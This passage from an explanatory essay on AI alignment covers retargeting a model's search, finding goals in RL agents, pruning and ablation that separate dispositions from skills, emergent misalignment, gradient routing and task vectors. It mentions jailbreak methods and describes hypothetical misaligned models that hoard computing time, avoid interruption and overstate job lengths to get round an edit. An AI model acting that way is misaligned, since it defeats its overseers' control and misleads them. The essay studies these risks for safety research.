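Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes the second assumption in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He considers it a very specific claim about how intelligence works, which people know little about. He also points out that searching takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in how it came up with those plans, and giving the final comparison a new target doesn't change how the model comes up with them.

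Shah adds that good search algorithms rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding where to look first, and that these tend to be specific to the goal. Another commenter gives the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Its search could serve many goals, but its methods for judging positions only estimate who is likely to win. Those methods would be little help with a goal about pawns, and Stockfish's precomputed tables of perfect endgame play would probably have to be recomputed. The commenter expects specialised methods to be so much faster that general ones can't compete, much as a good sorting algorithm is far faster than shuffling a list until it happens to be in order.

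Wentworth replies that a search process can produce its own heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of the constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide to which way to go wherever the exit is. He also argues that heuristics often depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a full calendar does well to choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday. He accepts that many specialised AIs may have no general search, but he doesn't think these will be the most dangerous systems.

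Shah came to think that a network could plausibly work the way Wentworth describes, though he still expects real systems to rely much more on what they learned in their domain. Another participant thought that retargeted systems would pursue their new goals less efficiently, but perhaps well enough. That might be acceptable to someone concerned only with safety, but someone who wants the donor's skill would lose part of it.

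### A* with the wrong heuristic

The disagreement can be made exact with A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. A* keeps a list of cells it has discovered and repeatedly expands the most promising one, which means checking its neighbours and adding them to the list. The most promising cell is the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start to the cell, and h, the heuristic, is an estimate of the number of steps from the cell to the goal.

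Suppose the search starts at cell 0 of the corridor, its goal is at +5, and its heuristic is the distance to +5. An engineer changes the goal to −5 but leaves the heuristic in place. The table compares some of the old heuristic's values with those of the right heuristic, the distance to −5.

| Cell | g | Old h | f with old h | Right h | f with right h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
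| +5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| +9 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 14 | 23 |
| −1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| −4 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| −5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

With the old heuristic, the new goal has an f of 15, so the search first expands the 14 cells with a lower f, ten from 0 to +9 and four from −1 to −4. (Cell +10 also has an f of 15, and the count assumes that the search breaks the tie in favour of −5.) With the right heuristic, the search expands only the five cells from 0 to −4 before it reaches the goal.

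With no heuristic (h always zero), the search would expand 9 cells, again if it broke the tie in favour of the goal. The old heuristic is therefore worse than none, because it leads the search to cells beyond the old goal. But the search still finds the new goal, because g keeps growing until the cells the heuristic favours no longer have the lowest g + h.

The penalty in a corridor is mild. With the two goals 50 cells from the start, the numbers are 149 and 50, so the search does about three times the necessary work. The penalty would be far worse in a problem with many options at each step. In a game with 30 legal moves in each position, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 30, so a heuristic that makes the search go even a few moves deeper than necessary can make it useless.

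Whether Shah or Wentworth is right about a particular network depends on how it stores h. It could store a rule, such as "the distance between this cell and the goal". The rule takes the goal as an input, so changing the goal also corrects the heuristic, as Wentworth expects. Or it could store the results as a list of numbers that falls from 5 at cell 0 to 0 at cell +5. Changing the goal would not change this list, so the engineer would have to find it and work out new values. Training might well produce a list if the goal never changed, because a rule that covers other goals would be unnecessary.

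A network might also have no search around the heuristic. Suppose an agent steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest h, and stays where it is if neither neighbour is lower. With the old heuristic, it walks to +5 and stops. Telling it that the goal is now −5 makes no difference, because it never uses the goal and has no g to push it elsewhere. The heuristic is the whole policy, so the engineer can't swap out the goal without replacing everything the agent knows about getting around the corridor.

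Replacing the estimate of distance to the goal is easy in a corridor, because anyone can write down the distance to −5. In chess or chip design, accurately estimating how far a position or a half-finished design is from success is most of the expertise, so an engineer who could write a new estimate wouldn't need the donor.

### Looking for goals in small agents

Researchers have looked for goals in agents trained with reinforcement learning to play simple games. These agents are much smaller than language models, and it is easy to see what they are doing.

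Some agents receive their goal as an input, so they have a goal slot by design. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies agents that learn an internal representation of each place and head for places whose representation resembles the goal's. These agents went to the nearest region with a similar representation, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When the researchers changed the representation of a patch of the environment to match the goal's, agents often took a detour through it. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent went around it. The researchers describe some of this work as preliminary, but it suggests that what an agent pursues depends partly on the goal slot and partly on what the network has learned to treat as similar to the goal.

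In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal that nobody had deliberately built in. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In mazes where the two routes diverged, the researchers predicted the network's choice using only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split. They were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seems to have had at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

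About halfway through the network, a layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the point of divergence in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

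They could also direct the network by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, which often made it go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. To measure this control, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move on the direct path to a chosen square. Across the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.695 means about a 3% chance of making every move correctly, although the network could still arrive after a wrong one. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

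The edited channels seem to represent where the cheese is, not the goal of reaching it. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the pattern of activations that the cheese produces was often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. The tendency to approach whatever the channels mark must lie in the weights that read them, which the experiment didn't isolate. The network also kept its tendency to head for the corner, since the edits became less effective for squares further from the path to it.

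In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found an agent that searches through possible plans, which neither of these experiments shows. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one bad push. It learned from 250 million practice moves, without being given a model of how the game works.

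The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The agent appeared to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and to change routes that turned out to be blocked. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five steps before acting, which is what we would expect if it used the time to search.

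Bush and colleagues then edited the plans in levels with a short and a long route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The agent walked the long route in 90–99% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 56–81%, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. With random patterns of similar size, the success rates were 28–34% and 4–32%.

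Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network plans its moves. The network stores future moves in particular channels, and the weights between these channels extend a plan from square to square. Obstacles put negative values into the channels. These values spread back along the plan and erase its last few steps, which lets another route emerge.

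This is good evidence that training can produce a real search process, as Wentworth's second assumption requires, but weaker evidence that the process can be retargeted. The edits by Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route, but it still solved the puzzle. An engineer could probably send boxes to new squares by making the network detect targets there. But neither team reports a place in the network to enter a different kind of goal, such as visiting every square without touching a box. The search that Taufeeque and colleagues describe starts at boxes and targets, so the aim of bringing them together seems to be part of the search.

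*Searching for Goals* set out to test retargeting directly. Its agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters to complete increasingly complex achievements. The game has many possible subgoals, which might encourage an agent to develop a planning process that can aim at any of them. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had about 5 million weights and was trained for a billion steps.

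*Searching for Goals* first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. Probes trained on the activations predicted likely goals accurately, but so did probes that saw only the game's state. Adding the patterns learned by the probes to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals either. The paper takes these results to mean that the agent doesn't represent its goals explicitly. The comparison between probes is weak evidence for this, because the game's state often makes the best next action obvious. Even if the agent did represent its goal, a probe that read it could hardly have beaten one that inferred it from the game. The failure to steer the agent is better evidence, but it applies only to goals stored in a form that these probes can find.

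The second attempt changed the agent's weights. The experimenter trained the agent further on one task at a time, such as killing cows, with a penalty for changing its weights too much, and then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01–1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent perform as well on the task as the agent with the extra training.

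*Searching for Goals* interprets this result as a sign that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes but no long-range planning that can be retargeted, which is a more modest claim than the discovery of goal weights. The extra training on coal, for example, may just strengthen an existing habit of going after coal when some is nearby. The sets of weights were also tied to specific tasks, so they could not be used to give the agent an arbitrary new goal. Moreover, the owner of a misaligned donor needs to remove an old goal, which is different from adding a new one with a small change to the weights.

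None of the experiments on these small agents removed a goal and then showed that the full skill remained. The experiments also can't show that larger systems work the same way. *Searching for Goals* suggests that language models may be easier to retarget because their training text could have taught them about almost any goal someone might choose.

### Instrumental subgoals

In Craftax, coal helps a player do other things, and the game also rewards players the first time they collect it. An agent's habit of gathering coal could therefore be both one of its goals and part of its skill, so better tools for reading networks might not settle which it is.

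In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) defines an instrumental goal as one that an agent pursues only as a step toward its final goal. He says that working out which instrumental goals to pursue is a hallmark of intelligence. For example, a strong chess player tries to control the centre of the board. This goal is both a motive, since it steers the player's moves, and knowledge of how to win, so a player who lost it would play worse.

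The orthogonality thesis applies only to final goals. Bostrom and others have argued that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists self-preservation and acquiring resources among the common ones. There are exceptions, especially when other agents react to an agent's goals. For example, an agent might benefit from changing its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be willing to deal with it.

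Suppose a donor is very good at running long research projects but has a final goal that its developers reject. Part of its skill is securing computing time in advance, keeping its access to important systems and avoiding interruptions. A donor with a harmless final goal would need the same habits to be as good at the work. An auditor who finds these habits in a recipient therefore can't tell from them whether the recipient also acquired the donor's final goal. Removing that goal might leave the habits in place, and the recipient would probably be worse at research without them.

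How serious this is depends on whether the donor works out its subgoals each time or stores them as habits. A donor that works like the navigation system would secure computing time only as part of a plan. Given a new final goal, it would replan and drop any subgoals that no longer helped. A donor that works like the commuter might keep collecting computing time even after its final goal changed.

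Storing a subgoal saves the effort of working it out again, and it saves the most effort when the subgoal comes up in many different tasks. Training is therefore most likely to make habits of the subgoals that help with almost any final goal. If so, a network could have a search process that accepts a new target, as Wentworth hopes, and still keep a habit of acquiring resources after an engineer changes the target.

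Experimenters could look for such habits by making a subgoal useless, for example by giving the Craftax agent all the coal it could ever need and seeing whether it kept mining. An agent that gathers coal only to make tools should stop, while one that mines out of habit would continue. A more capable system's behavior would be harder to interpret, because a careful planner may build up reserves in case its task changes. The test would distinguish a habit from a plan only if the extra resources were clearly useless and the system had enough information to know that.

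## How far skills and dispositions come apart in language models

Researchers have come closer to cleanly removing a trait from language models than from game-playing agents, although they usually remove a disposition, such as taking one side in political disputes. They then check the effect on skills like mathematics and coding.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a model complies with 80% of dangerous requests and solves 60% of a set of maths problems. An engineer switches off some of its weights, and the figures fall to 8% and 57%. This removes 90% of the disposition to comply and 5% of the skill at maths. Switching off a different set of weights instead lowers the figures to 40% and 30%, which removes half of each.

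Each cut gives one point on a graph, with the skill lost on the horizontal axis and the disposition removed on the vertical axis. The engineer can plot a curve by making cuts of different depths. If the two properties are completely separable, the curve goes straight up, because the cuts remove the whole disposition before any of the skill. If they are fully entangled, the curve follows the diagonal, because removing each 1% of the disposition also removes 1% of the skill. Separability is how far the curve bends from the diagonal towards the top left corner.

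The curve depends on the cutting method as well as the model. An imprecise cut can make separable properties look entangled, so a poor curve shows only that one method failed. A good curve can mislead if the skill tests are too narrow, or if the model still has the disposition but doesn't show it in the test.

One way to cut is pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, choose them with a loss, L = −log p(answer | request), which is high when the model gives an answer a low probability. For each weight W, they compute

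I = W × ∂L/∂W

where ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient on a harmful answer is −0.2, its score is −0.1, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes that answer less likely. The researchers score every weight on harmful answers and again on ordinary ones. They then prune the weights that contribute most to the harmful answers, except any that also rank high for ordinary tasks.

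Directional ablation changes activations instead. Researchers record a model's activations on prompts that bring out a disposition and on prompts that don't, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. If this direction is r and the model's current activations are x, ablation replaces x with

x' = x − (x·r)r

The product x·r measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that component from x. For example, if x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then x·r = 3 and x' = (0, 4).

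The side effects of deleting r depend on how much it overlaps with other directions. If a skill has unit direction s, an activation entirely along s keeps a fraction 1 − (r·s)² of its strength, measured along s. The loss is 1% at an overlap of 0.1 and 36% at 0.6. The three arrows drawn 120 degrees apart have overlaps of −0.5, which is why deleting the first concept left the second at 0.75.

### Cuts that spared most skills

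Orgad and colleagues pruned three chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, then tried to get harmful answers from them using jailbreaks, methods for getting past a model's refusals. One jailbreak supplies the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. Another prunes the weights responsible for refusal. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail, so a model that stopped refusing but wrote nothing usable got a low score.

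Pruning 0.0005–0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in the smallest model) sharply reduced harmful answers in all three models. The models mostly kept their performance in maths, coding, knowledge and reasoning. Pruning random weights of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, didn't have the same effect. Different kinds of harm also seem to share a mechanism, because pruning weights found using requests for malware also made the models worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

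The cut lowered the models' scores most on tests of following instructions, partly because it made them overcautious. They also refused more harmless questions about finance. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. The method failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities, which suggests that it doesn't find separation everywhere.

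Safety training appears to create much of the separation. The trade-off curves were better for models with safety training than for the same models after pretraining alone, and better for larger models. Orgad and colleagues followed the change in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. In the early versions, the apparent separation came mostly from refusal and collapsed when the researchers disabled refusal. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, pruning could impair harmful answers even without refusal.

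The researchers acknowledge that they would need a controlled experiment to separate the effect of safety training from that of extra training in general. If they are right, the result is least useful for removing goals that developers haven't noticed, which is where developers most need help. Safety training targets behaviour they already know about, so it may not have made unnoticed goals easier to remove.

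Harmful output is also only partly a disposition. The jailbreaks pushed the models to comply, so the tests mostly measured capability. Pruning left much of the underlying knowledge in place, since the pruned models could still recognise dangerous requests and explain the danger, and further training on harmful examples restored most of the harmful answers.

Refusal is a clearer case of a disposition. Orgad and colleagues could impair either refusal or the ability to write harmful answers without impairing the other. This passes the two-way test for separate parts, though the skill was narrow.

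The best published trade-off involves political values. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London on two open Qwen models, with 35 and 397 billion weights. The developers wanted the models' answers on contested topics to follow a document called the Public AI Constitution. They found a direction that separated politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones, removed it by editing the weights, then trained the models with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers.

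Five language models voted on the ideological lean of each answer to the geopolitical questions. On a scale of 0 to 100, both tested models' realignment scores rose by roughly 75 points, while their average accuracy on 18 capability tests changed by at most one point. Their refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points.

Some of this success came from a less damaging way to remove an activation's component along r. An engineer can put more of the correction into coordinates that barely affect the model's predictions, as long as it removes the same amount along r. Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8), the activation extends 1 unit along r, and damage equals the squared change in the first coordinate plus four times the squared change in the second. Plain ablation, which subtracts a multiple of r, would subtract (0.6, 0.8) and cause 0.6² + 4 × 0.8² = 2.92 units of damage. Subtracting (1.15,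 0.39) causes only about 1.9 units and removes the same amount along r, because 0.6 × 1.15 + 0.8 × 0.39 is also about 1.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with plain ablation by measuring how far each made the edited model's predictions drift from the original's. For the same reduction in unwanted answers, their method caused between a fifth and a half as much drift. A developer who had tried only plain ablation would have concluded that the political slant was more entangled with everything else in the model than it was.

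The developers measured all these figures themselves, and a broader table in the same report is less favourable. The larger model's overall average rose slightly after realignment, from 73.0 to 73.6, but its robustness score fell from 66.7 to 42.2, and its score on adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, fell from 95.9 to 78.8. An average can therefore stay within a point despite a large loss in something a developer cares about. The smaller model lost only about 1.5 points on each of those two scores. The developers ran the models in reasoning mode for this table but not for the main comparison, which might account for part of the discrepancy.

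### Cuts that took the skill too

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of safety training in the weights. They found the main directions of the task vector for this training. Together, these directions span a subspace, much as two arrows on a table span the tabletop. Some earlier researchers had hoped that such a subspace would contain safety and little else, so that developers could protect a model during later fine-tuning by controlling changes within the subspace.

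The researchers tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 74% to 81% on a maths test, but its harmfulness also rose from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then removed the part of the fine-tuning update that lay in the supposed safety subspace, which reduced both maths ability and harmfulness. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness about as fast, with less loss of maths ability.

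This seems to be because the main directions are ones along which any training strongly affects behaviour. In the models with standard alignment training, the update from harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with the update from maths than with the reverse of the alignment update. Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region in the activations either, where two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than one of them had with harmless maths prompts. These results rule out a simple linear subspace that their methods could find, but safety might still depend on scattered individual weights.

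In other cases, a model's behaviour looks entangled and ablation improves it. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) took 17 descriptions of good and bad actions and wrote each one with four levels of grammatical error. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29.

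The same problem appeared when the researchers added a watch or other object to each scene. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value followed the morality of the scene much more closely than the object's real price. The entanglement was already present in models that had only been pretrained, so safety training can't be its only cause. It was also no stronger in small models than in large ones, which Cho and colleagues take as a sign that superposition isn't responsible.

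They then removed the moral direction while the models rated grammar and prices. Plain ablation didn't work reliably, so they subtracted twice as much,

x' = x − 2(x·r)r

which reverses the moral component instead of deleting it. In the earlier example, (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4). When the researchers did this in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. The correlation between its ratings of economic value and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral value had been interfering with a skill, and the skill improved without it.

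Changing one of a model's values can also change others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, found that pushing a model towards valuing achievement also made it value power and stimulation more, which they call value leakage. They report much less leakage when they adjusted a small set of neurons instead of a whole direction, and most of what remained was between related values. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.6% before the neuron adjustment and 72.8% after it. One method that used whole directions reduced the score to 65.7%, but another reached 72.3%, so adjusting neurons isn't always the better way to preserve skills.

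### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that they fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. By this standard, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

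They also trained a model on the same code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Both models had practised writing the same vulnerable code, but the apparent intent behind it differed, so the skill alone doesn't explain the disposition. Teaching a recipient a skill may therefore change its disposition, and how the examples are presented can affect how much it changes.

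Nadaf compares two explanations. The first is that training text is evidence about its author. A model has learned during pretraining that someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is likely to be unpleasant in other ways, so fine-tuning on such code changes its picture of the author, which it uses for every subject. This would explain why the security course made a difference. The second is that training changes many weights, some of which also affect unrelated behaviour, so broad misalignment would be a side effect that doesn't depend on a picture of the author. Cho and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that different kinds of badness are already close together in the model before fine-tuning.

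To test the first explanation, Nadaf looked for the picture of the author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. He had the model read identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the introduction had described the speaker. The differences had similar directions for answers on four unrelated subjects, and together these directions form what he calls a persona subspace.

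He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, after which 27.7% of its answers to questions on other subjects were misaligned. When he ablated the persona subspace throughout training, none were. Ablating random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that narrow training uses something the model already has, as the first explanation predicts.

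However, the ablation also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, and a measure of how well it had learned this narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. That measure came from the same alignment scores as the main result, so it would have fallen whenever the answers improved. Nadaf did not test general skills separately. Reckless advice on one subject may also be part of the persona, which would make it impossible to keep one and remove the other.

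Nadaf also tested whether a model could lose the misaligned disposition and still portray a bad character on request. He tried to isolate the part of the disposition that was separate from the ability to portray such a character, and ablated only that part. If the two were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability. The standardised difference was −0.23, which means the ability fell slightly more, but the confidence interval included zero. The experiment found no separation, but it was too weak to rule one out. When he instead prevented fine-tuning from changing a related set of directions in the weights, the score for portraying a bad character fell from 9.31 to 3.50. With a similar restriction on random directions, the score was 9.56.

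Timing also mattered, since ablating the persona subspace in a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misaligned answers. In another test, Nadaf edited the weights to remove the persona directions and then added the persona back in increasing amounts. The edited model began to misbehave at the same amount as the unedited one, whereas a model that had lost the disposition should have needed more.

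Orgad and colleagues scored weights using answers from models fine-tuned to give bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. They pruned weights from the original models based on these scores, then repeated the fine-tuning. The new models still learned to give the bad advice, but far fewer of their answers on other subjects were misaligned. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers to direct requests didn't have this effect, so two dispositions that both count as harmful seem to rely on different weights.

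All of this depends on an effect that doesn't appear in every experiment. In Nadaf's runs with insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% when he presented the code as educational, so the original contrast was missing or reversed. He cites one study in which emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across open models, and another in which it depended on the fine-tuning method. His findings come from a single model, and nobody has shown that they hold for larger ones.

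### Why the results differ

A maths benchmark is an easy test of whether removing a harmful persona damages a model's skills, because a model can solve equations without representing a villain. A model does need to represent a villain to portray one, so a model that has lost the disposition to be cruel could plausibly keep all of its mathematical skill and still be bad at writing cruel characters or predicting what a criminal will do next. Developers may therefore find it easier to get a donor's skill in proofs than its skill in anticipating attackers.

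The cuts also differ in precision. Orgad and colleagues chose weights one at a time and protected those that ordinary tasks needed. Ponkshe and colleagues removed whole directions, selected for how much safety training had changed them, without protecting those that maths needed. As expected, the first method did less damage. The two results are compatible, because a disposition can depend on a small set of scattered weights even if no broad subspace contains it.

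Model size may matter too. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion weights or fewer, while Orgad and colleagues found that separation increased with size. No study has yet made a fair comparison, which would mean applying each kind of cut to the same model and then running every test on it, including the portrayal of bad characters. It would also mean checking whether a little further training brought the disposition back.

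In the argument about unreadable weights, the results weaken the claim that skills and dispositions always depend on the same parts of a model, but they don't support the claim that the two never do. How cleanly a skill or disposition can be separated from the rest of the model depends on which one it is, and developers can't yet predict this in advance.

### Training a model so that parts come out cleanly

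Developers could also plan, before training begins, to separate a model's skills from its dispositions. They could train a network in which most weights are zero, so that its circuits are easier to trace. They could also use gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024) to control which part of a network learns from which data.

In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient (the direction and size of the change to make) for every weight, so any example can change any part of the network. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. The mask usually contains only ones, which let a change through, and zeros, which block it. If a biology text gives an ordinary weight a gradient of 0.3 and a weight reserved for biology a gradient of 0.5, the mask turns these into 0 and 0.5, so the text changes only the reserved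 weight.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. To produce a model that knows little biology, it works as follows:

1. Reserve a small block of weights in every layer for biology.
2. On texts labelled as biology, let the model use all its weights to make predictions, but update only the reserved ones.
3. On texts that are clearly about something else, set the reserved weights to zero during the prediction and update the others, so that the rest of the network learns to work without the block.
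4. On texts with no clear label, train normally.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The earlier version blocked the error signal as it passed back through the network, which also distorted the updates to other weights. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally, then discards the unwanted ones.

Deleting biology texts from the training data is a simpler way to keep biology out of a model, but the model still learns from any text the filter misses. Routing should handle missed texts better. Once the reserved block has started to specialise, even unlabelled biology texts should mostly change that block, because the model already uses it for the subject. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled,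 or 144 million tokens (words or parts of words). After they deleted the reserved block, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, reserving for biology one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, which move information between words, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. At any given level of general knowledge, deleting this block made the model worse at predicting biology articles than filtering biology out of the training data did. Reaching the same general knowledge took about 5–6% more computing power. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model did better than one trained on data with those subjects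 also filtered out.

The knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers retrained the model on biology and counted the steps until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. It needed 350 steps, as did a model trained with the strict filter. A model made to unlearn biology after training, using a standard method, needed only 50. By this measure, routing is much closer to removing knowledge than to suppressing it.

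These models are thousands of times smaller than leading systems, and Shilov and colleagues measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could carry out dangerous tasks. Someone could also give the finished model the missing facts in a prompt. Still, the experiments show that training can create a boundary that would be hard to find afterwards. A developer could keep two versions of the model, one with the block and one without. The researchers didn't try moving the block into a different model, where it might not work because it learned to work with the rest of this network.

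Both applications localised knowledge, and goals would be harder to localise. The method needs at least some labelled examples of what it is meant to isolate. A classifier can recognise a biology article by its words, but a goal can influence a model's answers on any subject. Developers also can't label examples of a goal they don't know the model will acquire. They might do better with a known disposition, for example by routing deceitful authors' texts into a reserved block. But emergent misalignment suggests that a model uses its representation of an author for all subjects, in which case much of the network would probably connect to that block.

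### From a disposition to a goal

Even if a disposition can be removed cleanly, its removal may reveal little about a model's goals. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, considers emergent misalignment mildly good news. If bad behaviours occur together, good ones may too, so training a model to act well in one area might improve its behaviour in others. But it argues that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it, and that light training can make the same model profess virtue or vice. It considers the mechanism that selects between these personas most important, and removing one persona could leave that mechanism unchanged.

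Experimenters can measure a disposition by counting answers, but the count can be misleading when the disposition is a goal. Suppose a donor has the goal of getting as much computing time as it can, and requests more from its users in 40% of its tasks. An engineer finds and ablates a direction for these requests. The requests stop, all the donor's skills survive, and the trade-off curve goes straight up. The donor then starts to overstate how long its jobs will take, which gets it the same computing time. The curve accurately measures the habit of asking, but not the goal. To measure the goal, the engineer would have to count every way the donor could get more computing time, including ways it had no reason to use before the ablation.

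## Moving weights and directions from one network to another

A developer who wants one skill from a donor model can copy some of its weights, or a direction from its activations, into a model they trust more, without first removing the donor's unwanted behaviors. But unless they understand the weights or direction, they can't tell what else they are copying.

### Task vectors and merging

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Adding a task vector τ (the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before) to a model with weights θ gives

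θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ sets how much of the vector to add. With λ = 1, adding the vector to the original model recreates the fine-tuned one. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by testing different values on examples they had set aside.

An engineer can also merge several fine-tuned models by adding all their task vectors to the model they came from. The general form, in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), is

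θ_new = θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and satellite images. Merging two of these copies produced a single model that retained, on average, 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy. Merging all eight retained at most 91.2%.

Subtracting a task vector removes an ability or a tendency. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The original's toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure. The method removed the tendency cleanly, at least by these two measures,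 but the researchers knew which tendency they wanted to remove and had plenty of text that would train it.

Task vectors can also stand in for missing training data. Ilharco and colleagues built a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive by taking the task vector for judging Amazon reviews, adding the vector for predicting Yelp text, and subtracting the vector for predicting Amazon text. The medium-sized model they tested reached 93.0% accuracy without training on any labelled Yelp reviews, compared with 92.3% for a model trained only on Amazon reviews and 93.4% for one trained on labelled Yelp reviews. An engineer might hope to remove deception from a transferred skill the same way, by taking the task vector of a skilled but deceptive model and subtracting the vector of a model that is only deceptive.

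### Why the two networks need a shared starting point

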